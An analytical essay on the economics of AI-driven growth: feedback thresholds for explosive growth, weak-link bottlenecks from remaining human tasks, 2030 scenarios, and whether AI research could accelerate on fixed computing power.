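The third case is the quickest even though its sum is lower than the second's, probably because its feedback loop runs mainly through software. AI software already improves several times faster than chips and far faster than technology in general, so such a loop completes more rounds in a year. The sum shows whether growth will accelerate, but when it does depends on many other factors.

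This case also comes closest to what the research-first camp expects, with AI taking over its own development while people still do most other work. The remaining 5 per cent is still important, because software research contributes 1, which only reaches the threshold. Small amounts of automation in chips, production and general research add another 0.33, of which 0.25 comes from chips.

None of the dates are forecasts. Davidson and colleagues call the six-year case an illustrative, back-of-the-envelope calculation, and the simulations assume unrealistic rates of investment. These rates affect the dates, because heavier investment produces more AI workers at the start. The threshold doesn't depend on them, because when an economy always invests the same share of its output, investment grows by the same percentage as output, whatever the share.

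The equations also let every improvement feed back immediately, whereas training a model takes months and building a chip factory takes years. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* calls the time taken by one trip around a feedback loop its generation time, and proves that output can reach infinity at a finite date only if the generation time shrinks rapidly towards zero. If the first trip took two years, the second one year, the third six months and so on, infinitely many trips would fit into four years. If every trip took at least a month, growth might still be extraordinarily fast, but output would not reach infinity at any finite date.

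### How far to trust the weights

Much depends on the 5 for chips, which accounts for about two-thirds of the total weight. The estimate credits chip researchers with all the progress in chips, but they have also relied on optics, chemistry, materials science and software from other fields. Trammell and Korinek accept the figure only on the assumption that chip research gained nothing from such spillovers, which is hard to believe. A lower figure would raise the 13 per cent threshold considerably:

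| $r$ for chip research | Share of every activity that AI must automate | Share needed if AI automates only chip research |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 13% | 20% |
| 2.5 | 20% | 40% |
| 1 | 28% | 100% |
| 0.32 (as in general research) | 35% | Not enough |

Even in the last row, the threshold for equal automation is about a third of tasks, so a growth explosion would not require full automation. The claim that chip research alone could cause one is much more fragile. The economy would not lose the spillovers, since AI could also speed up research in optics and chemistry, and the general version of the model allows for such links between fields. But the credit would move from chip research to research more broadly, and AI would have to automate more of that broader research.

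The six-year case depends more on software, and accelerates only if $r$ for software is above about 0.67. The central estimates in the table are all above that value, but the lower ends of the ranges for chess (0.53) and for running AI models (0.45) are not.

These ranges probably understate the uncertainty, because the estimates depend on what counts as research effort. Erdil and colleagues explain why this is difficult to decide even for chess. Counting only the people who work on the best chess programs gives a lower estimate of $r$ than counting everyone who works on game-playing software, because the smager group grew faster. Either count may also miss growth in the computing power available for experiments. If some of the progress came from faster computers, more researchers alone would achieve less than the estimates suggest.

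Erdil and colleagues want to use data to choose the best measure of research effort, but in many fields no available measure explains progress better than a formula that ignores effort. Tadepalli has a similar problem measuring output, because estimates of how fast AI software becomes more efficient differ by a factor of ten.

The model also lets plentiful AI labour easily make up for scarce human labour, because it combines tasks with an elasticity of substitution of one. If AI does 20 per cent of the tasks and AI labour increases a thousandfold while human labour stays the same, the combined output of the tasks rises fourfold. With an elasticity of 0.5, it would rise by only about 25 per cent. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that bottlenecks from scarce human labour are important, but find that growth can still accelerate if AI keeps taking over new tasks fast enough.

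For the same reason, a task counts as automated only if AI can do it without people. Much of the AI use at leading companies in 2026 may therefore not count towards the 13 per cent.

One simplification works in the opposite direction, because the model assumes that better software gives the economy more AI workers but not more capable ones. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* calls such models a rough lower bound, since developers could also use research to make AI more intelligent and presumably would when that was more useful.

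### Research and production compared

Besiroglu's question about relative importance has a numerical answer in this model. When AI automates an equal share of everything, chip research supplies 66 per cent of the feedback, software research and production 13 per cent each, and general research 7 per cent. If $r$ for chips were 1, chip research, software research and production would each supply 28 per cent, and general research 15 per cent. Research as a whole would still supply 72 per cent.

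By Erdil and Barnett's figures, the United States spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour, so 1 per cent of general research is about a twentieth as much work, measured in wages, as 1 per cent of all production. It has about half the weight, however, so automating general research adds about ten times as much to the feedback per dollar of wages replaced as automating ordinary work does. Erdil and Barnett use the same spending figures to argue that broad automation would be worth more than automated research. Both conclusions can be right, because theirs is about the immediate gain in output if AI takes over all of each kind of work, while the one drawn from the weights is about acceleration.

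The model also supports the claim that automating research is sufficient more clearly than Trammell and Korinek's first case does. If AI automated all three kinds of research and no production, the terms would add up to 6.53. With $r$ for chips cut to 0.32, they would still add up to 1.85, or to 1.35 if $r$ for software were also halved. Trammell and Korinek's result is weaker because their AI researchers improve technology in general but not the chips and software that determine how many AI researchers there can be. If AI automated only production, the total would be just 0.84 with a 10 per cent fixed factor, however many factories and robots the economy built.

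## The case that work left to people will hold growth down

Davidson and colleagues' low thresholds assume that plentiful AI labour can make up for scarce human labour. Many growth economists doubt this because an economy needs many kinds of work and can skip few of them. They expect the tasks that still require people to hold growth down for decades, even if AI takes over most research and most production.

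They call such tasks weak links. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) gives an example from economists' own work. Computers can invert a matrix very quickly, but people have still had to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. In a passage reproduced in Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), Jones writes that a desktop computer has roughly 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s, yet its user is not 100 million times more productive.

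### Why output stays finite

Suppose output depends equally on two tasks, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between them. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the amounts of each task, output is their harmonic mean:

$$Y = \frac{2}{1/x_1 + 1/x_2}$$

Both amounts start at 1, so output is 1. If AI then does ten times as much of the first task while people do the same amount of the second, output rises to 1.82. A hundred times as much raises it to 1.98, and no amount raises it above 2.

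Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, give a general formula. If AI can do without limit the tasks that account for a share $s$ of all costs, and nothing else changes, output rises to

$$\left(\frac{1}{1-s}\right)^{\sigma/(1-\sigma)}$$

times its starting level, where $\sigma$ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. The table applies the formula to three cases.

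| Tasks that AI does without limit | $\sigma = 0.3$ | $\sigma = 0.5$ | $\sigma = 0.75$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software (2% of costs) | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Half of all paid work (a third of costs) | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| Everything except 5% of costs | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

The middle row is Jones and Tonetti's rough stand-in for all work people could do remotely at a computer. At their preferred elasticity of 0.3, an unlimited free supply of this work would make the economy less than a fifth richer.

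That figure is low partly because the formula leaves the displaced workers idle. If they all moved into the remaining jobs, twice as many people would be doing that work, and output would rise by 48 per cent. If capital then grew in line with output, the economy would end up about 2.7 times its original size, which is still a ceiling but a much higher one.

A ceiling on output also doesn't rule out explosive growth before it is reached. If AI took over all work except tasks that make up 5 per cent of costs within a decade, output would grow by about 14 per cent a year at an elasticity of substitution of 0.3, and by 35 per cent a year at 0.5. Growth would then stop, or fall to the rate at which people improve at the remaining work.

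Jones and Tonetti choose a low elasticity of substitution between tasks for two reasons. First, the preferred estimate in one survey of the elasticity between capital and labour is 0.3. The elasticity between tasks should be no higher, because the capital-labour figure also reflects firms giving more tasks to machines when labour is scarce. Second, computers' share of national income rose to about 4.3 per cent during the dot-com boom but has since fallen to 3.0 per cent, although computing power has grown enormously. If the elasticity were above one, that share should have kept growing as computing became cheaper.

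### What machines have contributed since 1950

In Jones and Tonetti's model, a firm gives each task to a worker or a machine, whichever is cheaper. The two are perfect substitutes within a task, but tasks are poor substitutes for one another. Workers and machines can each become more productive, at rates that differ by task.

Automating a task does not raise productivity at the moment of the switch, because firms switch when the machine and the worker cost the same. The gain comes later, as the machine's productivity grows faster than the worker's. Suppose each can do a job for $10, and the machine's productivity grows 3.6 percentage points a year faster. After ten years, at unchanged wages and rental prices, the machine does the job for about 30 per cent less than the worker would.

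TFP growth therefore has two parts:

$$g_{TFP} = \left(g_{\text{other}} + g_{\text{people}}\right) + s_K\left(g_{\text{machines}} - g_{\text{people}}\right)$$

The first part combines people's improvement at their tasks with other sources of productivity, such as better products. The second part is the extra improvement of machines, weighted by capital's share of income, $s_K$.

To fill in the equation, Jones and Tonetti needed the share of tasks that machines had taken over. They used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to search the literature on each industry and list at least 100 essential tasks that people could in principle do and that the industry already needed at the start of the period. The tool then estimated how far firms had automated each task at roughly ten-year intervals. The automated share is the average across tasks. For American private business, it rose from 33 per cent in 1950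 to 81 per cent in 2023, which means machines took over about 1.7 per cent of the remaining human tasks each year.

As machines take over tasks, people concentrate on fewer of them, which raises the effective productivity of their labour. With an elasticity of 0.3, automation at this pace raises it by $1.7/0.7$, or 2.4 per cent a year. The official data imply that it rose by 2.3 per cent a year, so people's own improvement and all other sources together contributed about −0.1 per cent.

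Such a low figure is less surprising given that the official data already count education separately. Jones and Tonetti say that today's graduates would probably not be much better than those of 1950 at inverting matrices or writing essays without a computer.

Machines must therefore account for nearly all of TFP's growth of 1.2 per cent a year. Since capital received 35 per cent of income on average, machines' productivity must have grown about 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people's. In the five industries that Jones and Tonetti studied separately, the gap ranges from 3.2 points in agriculture to 9.5 in computers. They assume that the tasks firms automate use at least as much labour as the average remaining task. If so, all these figures are lower bounds. They defend the assumption with Moravec's paradox, which implies that the tasks best suited to machines are ones that take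 people a lot of labour.

They then asked what would have happened if machines had kept improving but had taken over no new tasks after 1950. American business would have lost at least 87 per cent of its TFP growth. Improving machines would have made a third of the tasks very cheap, while the other two-thirds improved at the pace of human labour. If machines had instead stopped taking over new tasks in 1987, the car industry would have lost 57 per cent of its later TFP growth, retail and software 50 per cent each, and the computer industry 20 per cent.

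The 87 per cent measures how much of the growth depended on spreading machines to new tasks. That growth can't be credited to automation alone, because firms would not have automated those tasks if the machines had not improved.

These results depend heavily on ChatGPT's estimates of the automation rate. If the true rate was half as high, the gap between machines and people in private business shrinks from 3.6 points to 0.1, and in the software industry it turns negative. In a January version of the paper, Jones and Tonetti called these estimates the key "weak link" in their results. In that version, they put the gap at 5 points or more and attributed essentially all TFP growth after 1950 to the spread of automation. The elasticity matters less, since freezing automation still removes 57 per cent of growth when $\sigma$ is 0.1.

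### An explosion that takes decades

To model future growth, Jones and Tonetti add research to the model. Part of output funds research, which produces new ideas that improve machines. Better machines take over more tasks in both production and research, so output rises and funds more research. They run this feedback loop at two speeds.

In the slower run, AI continues the historical trend in American business, with machines improving 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth in income per person rises from 2 per cent a year to only 2.5 per cent by 2075. In 2060, incomes are 13 per cent higher than they would have been without the acceleration.

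In the faster run, machines throughout the economy improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry. Growth passes 6 per cent by 2030 and approaches 10 per cent by 2040, and output reaches infinity shortly before 2060. The run starts in 2020 with growth already at 4.2 per cent, about twice the actual rate, so it is better evidence of how long an explosion might take, about 40 years, than of when it might happen. Jones has since revised the numbers upwards. In slides from May 2026 with the same title as the essay, growth reaches 13 per cent in the run now called "Moore's Law Everywhere", and Jones concludes that growth could explode, "but slowly". According to Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), the later version of the model reaches 13 per cent in 2040 and uses an elasticity of 0.2.

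Long-run growth depends on whether machines can eventually do the last few tasks. If they can, growth explodes in both the faster and the slower run. If 3 per cent of tasks always need people, growth eventually falls to 0.5 per cent a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people improve. In the slower run, the two outcomes look almost identical for the next 75 years, so we might not be able to tell from decades of growth statistics which one is coming.

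In a middle case, the human share of tasks shrinks towards zero but never reaches it. Growth then explodes if a measure of the model's total feedback is above one. This measure is 2.06 in the faster run and 0.95 in the slower one. Because 0.95 is so close to one, growth in the slower run would eventually settle at 19 per cent a year, but only after a very long transition. The approximate formula for the measure also depends on ChatGPT's automation rate. If that rate is halved, the feedback falls below 0.6 and long-run growth falls below 2 per cent.

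### Three scenarios for 2030

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) uses shorter-run scenarios to estimate what AI could do to the American economy by 2030. It attaches no probabilities to them. Anton Korinek also co-wrote the Trammell and Korinek review and Davidson and colleagues' model. The table combines the scenario results with figures from Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026).

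| Scenario | Share of the economy's tasks that AI does | GDP compared with no AI | Unemployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 4% | 1.6% higher | Little changed |
| Substantial | 12% | 8.3% higher | 4.6% |
| Extreme | Nearly a third | 32% higher | Nearly 12% |

The Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic, published the scenarios paper, and several of the paper's authors work for the company. Korinek is its head of transformative AI economic studies, according to NPR's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the U.S. economy* (2026), and Peter McCrory is one of its economists. Jones has been on leave from Stanford as a paid Anthropic employee since 30 June 2026, according to the author's note in Jones (2026), *AI与我们的经济未来*, a Chinese translation of the essay on weak links. Anthropic approached Jones only after that essay was finished. The scenarios paper states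 that its views are not necessarily the company's and that its authors used Claude for research and writing. Anthropic has an interest in how people see AI's effects, but it could benefit both from forecasts of rapid growth and from forecasts of manageable job losses.

The substantial scenario shows how the model works. AI can help with 30 per cent of the work that people do, firms use it for 40 per cent of that, and each use cuts costs by about 36 per cent. Labour accounts for 60 per cent of all costs. Multiplying these together gives an approximate gain in TFP:

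$$0.6 \times 0.30 \times 0.40 \times 0.45 = 0.032$$

The 0.45 is the 36 per cent saving on a logarithmic scale. The exact gain is about 3 per cent, much less than the 8.3 per cent rise in GDP. Most of the difference comes from investment, because automated work needs machines and computers.

Korinek and colleagues assume that the capital stock grows by 3 per cent for every 1 per cent rise in the price that owners can charge for its use. They chose 3 by halving the value in earlier work by Benjamin Moll and two co-authors, which describes an economy that takes decades to adjust. In the substantial scenario the price rises by 4.6 per cent, so the economy has about 14 per cent more capital, which adds roughly 5 per cent to GDP. If capital could not expand at all by 2030, AI would bring much less growth, and the extra demand for machines would mostly raise their owners' income. The model treats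 computers like any other capital and doesn't track people's saving.

Research contributes very little, even in the extreme scenario. The economy spends a fixed share of GDP on research, so if AI raises GDP by 5 per cent, research spending also rises by 5 per cent. That speeds up the growth of ideas by at most a twentieth, for example from 1 per cent a year to 1.05 per cent. In the extreme scenario, the extra research would eventually raise the stock of ideas by about 10 per cent, but by only 0.6 per cent by 2030.

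This is weak evidence against the research-first view, because the model excludes most of what that view relies on. In the model, AI helps research only by making the whole economy richer, and better ideas don't speed up automation. Korinek and colleagues call their estimate "likely a lower bound" and note that the model can't produce the kind of explosion Davidson and colleagues describe. The model also leaves out advances in robotics, which is largely why it stops at 2030.

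GDP growth in the extreme scenario still reaches 15 per cent a year in 2030, even though the elasticity between tasks is only 0.5, people still do most of the economy's work and research adds almost nothing. The growth comes from AI spreading very fast through office work, with almost all of the change coming after 2027. Weak links limit how much richer this spread can eventually make the economy, but they allow very fast growth while it is happening.

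### What double-digit growth would require

Moll and Imas doubt that growth will soon be this fast, although they are very optimistic about AI's abilities. They expect AI to affect growth only after long and unpredictable delays. Their five assumptions for double-digit growth are:

- AI automates work quickly throughout the economy.
- People keep spending heavily on whatever AI automates.
- Someone buys the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
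- AI-driven cyberattacks don't destroy much economic value.
- AI automates research, and technology improves explosively as a result.

The condition about spending is the weak-links argument applied to what customers buy. Suppose people spend half their money on automated goods and half on services that need a person, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between the two. If the automated goods become 90 per cent cheaper, their share of spending falls from 50 to 24 per cent. If they become 99 per cent cheaper, it falls to 9 per cent. As the share shrinks, each further improvement in automated goods does less for the economy as a whole. Moll and Imas expect people to spend the money that automation saves on messy jobs, scarce materials and goods they value for the human contact.

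Cyberattacks are on the list because AI can do damage as well as raise output. Jones makes the related point in the essay that weak links slow AI's benefits but can speed up its dangers, since breaking one essential link, such as the financial system, can be very damaging.

The condition about research looks too strict, because growth is fast in the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario and in models with fixed technology. The argument depends mostly on the first condition, because neither case is possible without rapid automation.

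Moll and Imas suggest thinking about how much richer people will be rather than how fast the economy will grow. An economy that doubles in 15 years grows by 4.7 per cent a year, close to their baseline of 4 to 5 per cent. One that grows tenfold in that time grows by 16.6 per cent a year. Doubling sounds like a big change and a tenfold rise sounds hard to believe, so people who start by picturing future incomes tend to predict slower growth. This is a useful check on intuition, but it isn't evidence about what AI can do.

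Their bet that annual growth in US output per person will stay below 15 per cent through 2033 is much more cautious than their baseline, since they could win even if growth reached 14 per cent. In the extreme scenario, where GDP grows by 15 per cent and the population grows slowly, growth in output per person would be close to the 15 per cent limit.

### How fast human tasks would have to disappear

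Davidson and colleagues reply that growth can still explode despite such bottlenecks if AI takes over the remaining human tasks fast enough. The share of work left to people has to shrink quickly enough to offset the growing scarcity of human labour. Partial automation can start the acceleration, but sustaining it indefinitely requires AI to take over every essential task.

Jones and Tonetti's equations show how fast "fast enough" might be. As long as labour's share of income is steady and other productivity doesn't change, income per person grows at roughly

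$$g \approx \frac{x}{1-\sigma} + g_{\text{people}}$$

where $x$ is the share of the remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. With $\sigma$ at 0.3, growth of 30 per cent a year requires $x$ to be about 17 per cent, ten times the historical rate of 1.7. A decade at that pace would reduce the tasks left to people from 19 per cent of the total to about 3 per cent. For growth to keep accelerating, $x$ itself would have to keep rising.

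The formula also helps to explain why growth in *GATE* exceeds 20 per cent a year with only 30 per cent of tasks automated, a result that surprised Potlogea and Ho. If machines took over 30 per cent of today's human tasks, Jones and Tonetti's formula implies that income per person would rise by about two-thirds. That amounts to less than 4 per cent a year if the rise is spread over 15 years, but more than 18 per cent a year if it takes three.

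*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes the gap between economists' forecasts and those of AI companies largely to economists taking weak links seriously. But Jones and Tonetti's two runs use the same elasticity, and one reaches 2.5 per cent growth in 2075 while the other reaches infinite output before 2060, because machines improve at different rates. Bayesian Investor likewise argues that the elasticity stops mattering once the scarcest inputs no longer involve human labour, and that nearly all of the disagreement with Jones is about when robots will be able to do general work as well as a typical person. Bayesian Investor expects robots to reach that level around 2030 and growth to reach at least 30 per cent by 2040, with energy rather than people as the main constraint.

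Jones and Tonetti suggest that people may spend several more decades doing work such as comforting a confused dementia patient through the night, rewiring a renovated building and running a kindergarten class. Self-driving cars support their caution, since they have taken more than 20 years to develop from a 2005 race for driverless vehicles. But Jones and Tonetti's industry data end between 2017 and 2023, before most of the recent progress in AI. Jones reports that in 2020 AI could complete, half of the time, software tasks that take a person about 9 seconds, and that by mid-2026 this had risen to tasks that take 12 hours. The historical automation rate may therefore be a poor guide to how fast office work will be automated, though software tests are much weaker evidence about jobs like rewiring a house.

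The weak-links view supports much of Erdil and Besiroglu's claim that everything has to scale together. Both imply that a shortage of something else would soon limit the gains from abundant research, software or computing power. The frozen-automation result also fits their emphasis on broad automation, since most growth after 1950 required machines to spread to new kinds of work. But the weak-links view also implies that the growth they forecast will be harder to achieve. They expect AI workers to multiply along with factories and power stations, but if even 5 per cent of the work the economy needs is beyond those workers, building more of everything else will eventually stop helping.

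## Whether AI research can speed up without more computing power

Once AI can do every task in AI research, the supply of human researchers will no longer limit progress, but computing power might. Both the AI researchers and the experiments that test their ideas need chips. If software research can accelerate on existing chips, it could advance much faster than the rest of the economy. Otherwise, it would need new chip factories and power stations, and Erdil's claim that everything has to scale at once would apply even to research done entirely on computers.

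### How a software-only explosion would work

Suppose a company has enough chips to run a million AI researchers. The researchers find an algorithm that does the same work with half the computing power, so the same chips can now run two million. Those two million double efficiency again, which makes room for four million, and so on. Each round doubles the number of researchers, but each doubling of efficiency is harder than the last.

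The returns to research, $r$, determine whether each doubling of efficiency takes less time than the one before. Each doubling takes $2^{1/r}$ times as much work as the last. At Forethought's central estimate of $r = 1.2$, that is 1.78 times as much work, but there are twice as many researchers to do it, so the doubling takes 89 per cent as long. The table assumes that the first doubling takes six months and that researchers never duplicate one another's work.

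| $r$ | Second doubling | Tenth doubling | Time to a thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 7.1 months | 29 months | 12 years |
| 1 | 6 months | 6 months | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 5.3 months | 2.1 months | 3 years |
| 2 | 4.2 months | 8 days | 20 months |

Progress accelerates at 1.2, but it would look nearly steady for the first few years. The term "explosion" better describes what happens at 2.

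### The objection from experiments

In its essay arguing for broad automation, Epoch AI accepts that a software-only explosion would be about as likely as not if researchers' effort were the only input. But researchers also need data from experiments, which take a lot of computing power. Among the software fields that Epoch AI compared, AI has had the fastest growth in computing power for experiments and the fastest software progress, each about three- to fourfold a year. This suggests that experiments matter, but it doesn't show to what extent additional thinking could replace them.

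Epoch AI took a figure from US manufacturing, where the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital is about 0.7. It argued that at that value, the acceleration would end before software became ten times as efficient.

The essay gives no calculation, but the formula for weak links can supply one. If thinking becomes unlimited while experiments stay fixed, research speeds up to a ceiling that depends on the elasticity and on experiments' share of research costs:

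| Elasticity | Experiments are a third of costs | Half | Two-thirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 times today's pace | 2 | 1.5 |
| 0.7 | 13 | 5 | 2.6 |
| 0.83 | About 200 | About 30 | About 7 |
| 0.91 | About 60,000 | About 1,000 | About 60 |

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) reconstructs Epoch AI's argument in this way, with equal shares, and gets a ceiling of about 6, which differs from 5 only because of rounding.

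A ceiling on the pace of research is not a ceiling on efficiency, however. Research at five times today's pace could eventually make software far more than ten times as efficient. What ends early is the acceleration. If software improves by 1 per cent, the same chips do 1 per cent more thinking, but total research effort rises by less because the number of experiments hasn't changed. It rises by thinking's share of research costs, so progress accelerates only if

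$$r \times \text{thinking's share} > 1$$

With equal shares, $r$ must be above 2 for progress to accelerate. When the elasticity is below one, thinking's share shrinks as thinking becomes plentiful. At an elasticity of 0.7 and an $r$ of 3, the acceleration ends once software is about five times as efficient. For it to last until software is ten times as efficient, $r$ would have to be about 3.7, which is higher than nearly all the central estimates for software.

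So Epoch AI's claim holds with equal shares, but it can fail if experiments are a smaller part of research. If they make up a third of costs and $r$ is 3, the acceleration lasts until software is about 25 times as efficient. But *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) includes an estimate that researchers' pay is only about a third of the cost of training AI models. If computing makes up the other two-thirds, $r$ would have to exceed 3 for acceleration to begin. Forethought's estimate of 1.2 should be compared with a lower threshold, because it already includes a deduction for scarce experiments.

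### Whether better software makes experiments cheaper

Forethought replies that the number of experiments need not stay fixed. An algorithm that halves the computing power needed to train a given model also halves the computing power needed to experiment on it. The same chips can then support twice as much thinking and twice as many experiments. Total research effort doubles, so the condition for acceleration is again that $r$ exceeds one, however poorly thinking and experiments substitute for each other.

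Better algorithms can speed up research without more computing power only if experiments on models of a fixed ability stay useful. If researchers have to test ideas on models close in size to the largest ones, better algorithms don't help, because the largest models grow more capable along with the experimental ones. Forethought replies that algorithms kept improving over the past decade even though the world's capacity for these near-frontier experiments fell, because the largest training runs grew faster than the supply of chips. This is good evidence that near-frontier experiments aren't strictly necessary, but computing power was also growing rapidly, and the evidence doesn't show that small experiments would be enough without that growth.

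Forethought also doubts that an estimate from manufacturing applies well to AI. Economists usually estimate the elasticity from cases where the ratio of labour to capital varies about twofold, whereas AI could multiply the amount of thinking many thousands of times. The estimates also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them cleverer or faster. Finally, firms substitute between labour and capital more easily when they have time to reorganise, and AI researchers might reorganise in days.

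A further argument is that the ceilings are implausibly low. Forethought thinks unlimited brilliant researchers could surely make AI progress more than ten times as fast, by designing better experiments, stopping bad ones early and improving every part of the software. It therefore puts the elasticity between about 0.83 and 1. This range is based on a judgement about what such researchers could do, informed by conversations with people in the field, and it assumes that experiments make up half of research costs. If they make up two-thirds, an elasticity of 0.83 limits the speed-up to about 7 times.

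Forethought also argues that AI could improve in ways that need few large experiments, for instance through better software built around existing models, and that only one of these ways has to work. Despite these arguments, it gives only a 10 to 40 per cent chance that software alone could deliver the equivalent of a hundred-thousandfold increase in training computation within a year.

### Measuring substitution inside AI companies

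In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure the elasticity in AI research directly, using 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Their method assumes that companies choose the cheapest mix of staff and computing power. If pay doubles relative to the price of computing and companies respond by using four times as much computing per employee, the elasticity is 2. If they don't change the mix, the elasticity is zero.

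The basic version gives an elasticity of 2.58, which means thinking could easily replace computing power. A second version counts near-frontier experiments instead of raw computing power and gives −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra thinking is useless without extra experiments.

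The same data can support both results because computing became much cheaper while models became much larger. As the price of computing fell, companies bought far more of it per employee, as they would if it could replace people. But the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than pay, and pay still shrank as a share of spending, as it would if companies couldn't do without the experiments.

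Both results held up in most of Whitfill and Wu's checks, although another way of calculating computing prices lowered the basic estimate to 0.89, below the threshold of one. Whitfill and Wu also had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed that every company used a third as much for research as for training, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite another estimate, that experiments took 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development computing that year and final training runs only 10 per cent. An error in the assumed ratio would matter little if the true ratio stayed constant, but the near-frontier result could be badly wrong if it changed over time.

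### Measuring the returns to software research

Estimates of $r$ for AI tend to be above one, but they don't show whether the need for experiments would hold research back. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated $r$ at 1.26 for computer vision and 1.89 for language models by comparing software progress with the number of papers published in each field. If the elasticity of substitution between thinking and experiments is one, and thinking makes up a third of research costs, only a third of each figure counts towards acceleration, which leaves 0.42 and 0.63.

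In Tadepalli's model, two things must improve quickly for research to speed up with a fixed stock of chips. AI has to take over more research tasks, or the remaining human tasks will hold research back. It also has to do more work per chip, or the chips will be spread ever more thinly over those tasks. Tadepalli used the growing length of the tasks that AI can complete to estimate how quickly it is taking over research tasks, and found the pace probably fast enough. It was less certain that efficiency would improve fast enough, because returns were barely above one.

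In 200,000 simulations that varied the inputs within plausible ranges, both conditions held 49 per cent of the time. Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion. The model leaves out the computing power used for experiments, so it can't be used to answer Epoch AI's objection.

Knowing how fast efficiency is improving would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty in these simulations. The lowest of Tadepalli's four estimates is especially relevant when the stock of chips is fixed. Hans Gundlach and colleagues retrained older AI designs with and without particular innovations. They accounted for a nearly 7,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, but only a factor of about 2.6 came from changes whose benefit did not depend on the scale of training. If only that factor counts, efficiency grew by about 9 per cent a year, and $r$ would be about 0.1.

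Cunningham and colleagues suggest a less gloomy reading. Companies may have found methods that work best at large scale because they expected to train ever larger models. If chips became scarce, companies would have more reason to look for other methods.

### How strong the feedback is now

Cunningham and colleagues also ask how much each improvement in AI speeds up research. They measure AI with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. They estimate that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both grown about threefold a year, which makes $r$ equal to 1. Doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. For progress to accelerate without more people or chips, that gain must at least double research effort, or raise it by at least about 15 per cent per point.

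Anthropic's models gained 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. The company's staff estimated that AI had made them about four times as productive, which works out at 9 per cent per point. Reaching the threshold would have required a nearly twelvefold increase in their productivity. Cunningham and colleagues consider even the fourfold estimate too high, but think the gain per point is growing.

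The comparison depends heavily on how fast algorithms improve. Cunningham and colleagues list one estimate of tenfold a year instead of threefold, which would raise $r$ to about 2 and lower the threshold to about 7 per cent. A fourfold gain in productivity would meet that threshold. A twofold gain, the top of the range in a separate survey of technical workers, would still fall short at about 4 per cent.

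Two of the co-authors discussed the findings in a research note for METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. They did not find overwhelming evidence for any single bottleneck, and they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### Limits on parallel research

The usual growth models assume that adding researchers always speeds up progress, however many there are already, and that the pace has no upper limit. They allow for duplicated work by making the pace rise less than proportionally with the number of researchers, but the percentage gain from each doubling stays the same. If each doubling raises the pace by 41 per cent, then ten thousand times as many researchers make progress a hundred times as fast.

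Phil Trammell, Epoch AI's head of economics, finds this implausible. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, gives the example of a robot factory. No number of today's engineers could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to identify, install and test improvements, probably several times over.

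AI research has steps like these too, since some of the calculations in a training run have to wait for earlier ones. More chips allow more experiments at once, but each experiment takes as long as before unless the chips get faster. A million AI researchers would also have to avoid repeating one another's work, learn from one another's results and combine what they find. They may be much easier to coordinate than people, since they can share code and records without years of training. Trammell expects easier coordination to bring a large one-time gain, but not to remove the limit.

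Whether and when an explosion happens depends on how quickly tools for dividing and coordinating research improve. If they keep up with the number of researchers, $r$ above one still leads to an explosion. If they improve more slowly than the number of researchers grows, but faster than technology in general, the explosion comes later. If they improve only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automated research may raise the growth rate without making growth accelerate indefinitely.

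Hardly anyone has studied which of these is most likely. Trammell suggests giving ever larger teams of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measuring how much each team achieves in a fixed time. The limit applies only to the number of researchers, so AI could still speed up research by becoming more intelligent or by approaching problems in more varied ways.

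Acceleration could also stall if AI improves only some of the software. If training involves two processes that each use half the computing power, eliminating the computing power needed for one only doubles overall efficiency. Google's AlphaEvolve, an AI agent that searches for better algorithms, made a key component of Gemini 23 per cent faster, according to Xataka's *Gemini 4 ha dado un salto enorme en calidad*. Whitfill and Wu put the resulting cut in training time at 1 per cent.

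Even if AI research kept accelerating, the acceleration might not spread to the rest of the economy. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the feedback loop needs only the narrow skills that improve algorithms. AI could get better at those skills ever faster while its ability to run a clinic or a building site improved at an ordinary pace.

### What AI companies report about their own pace

AI companies publish more about how much work AI does than about how fast their models improve. AI wrote 25 per cent of Google's new code in October 2024 and 75 per cent in 2026, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*. Anthropic says in *When AI builds itself* that handing a growing share of AI development to AI is speeding up its work. Its engineers each merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Its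 staff reported a productivity gain half that size, and even that was probably an overestimate.

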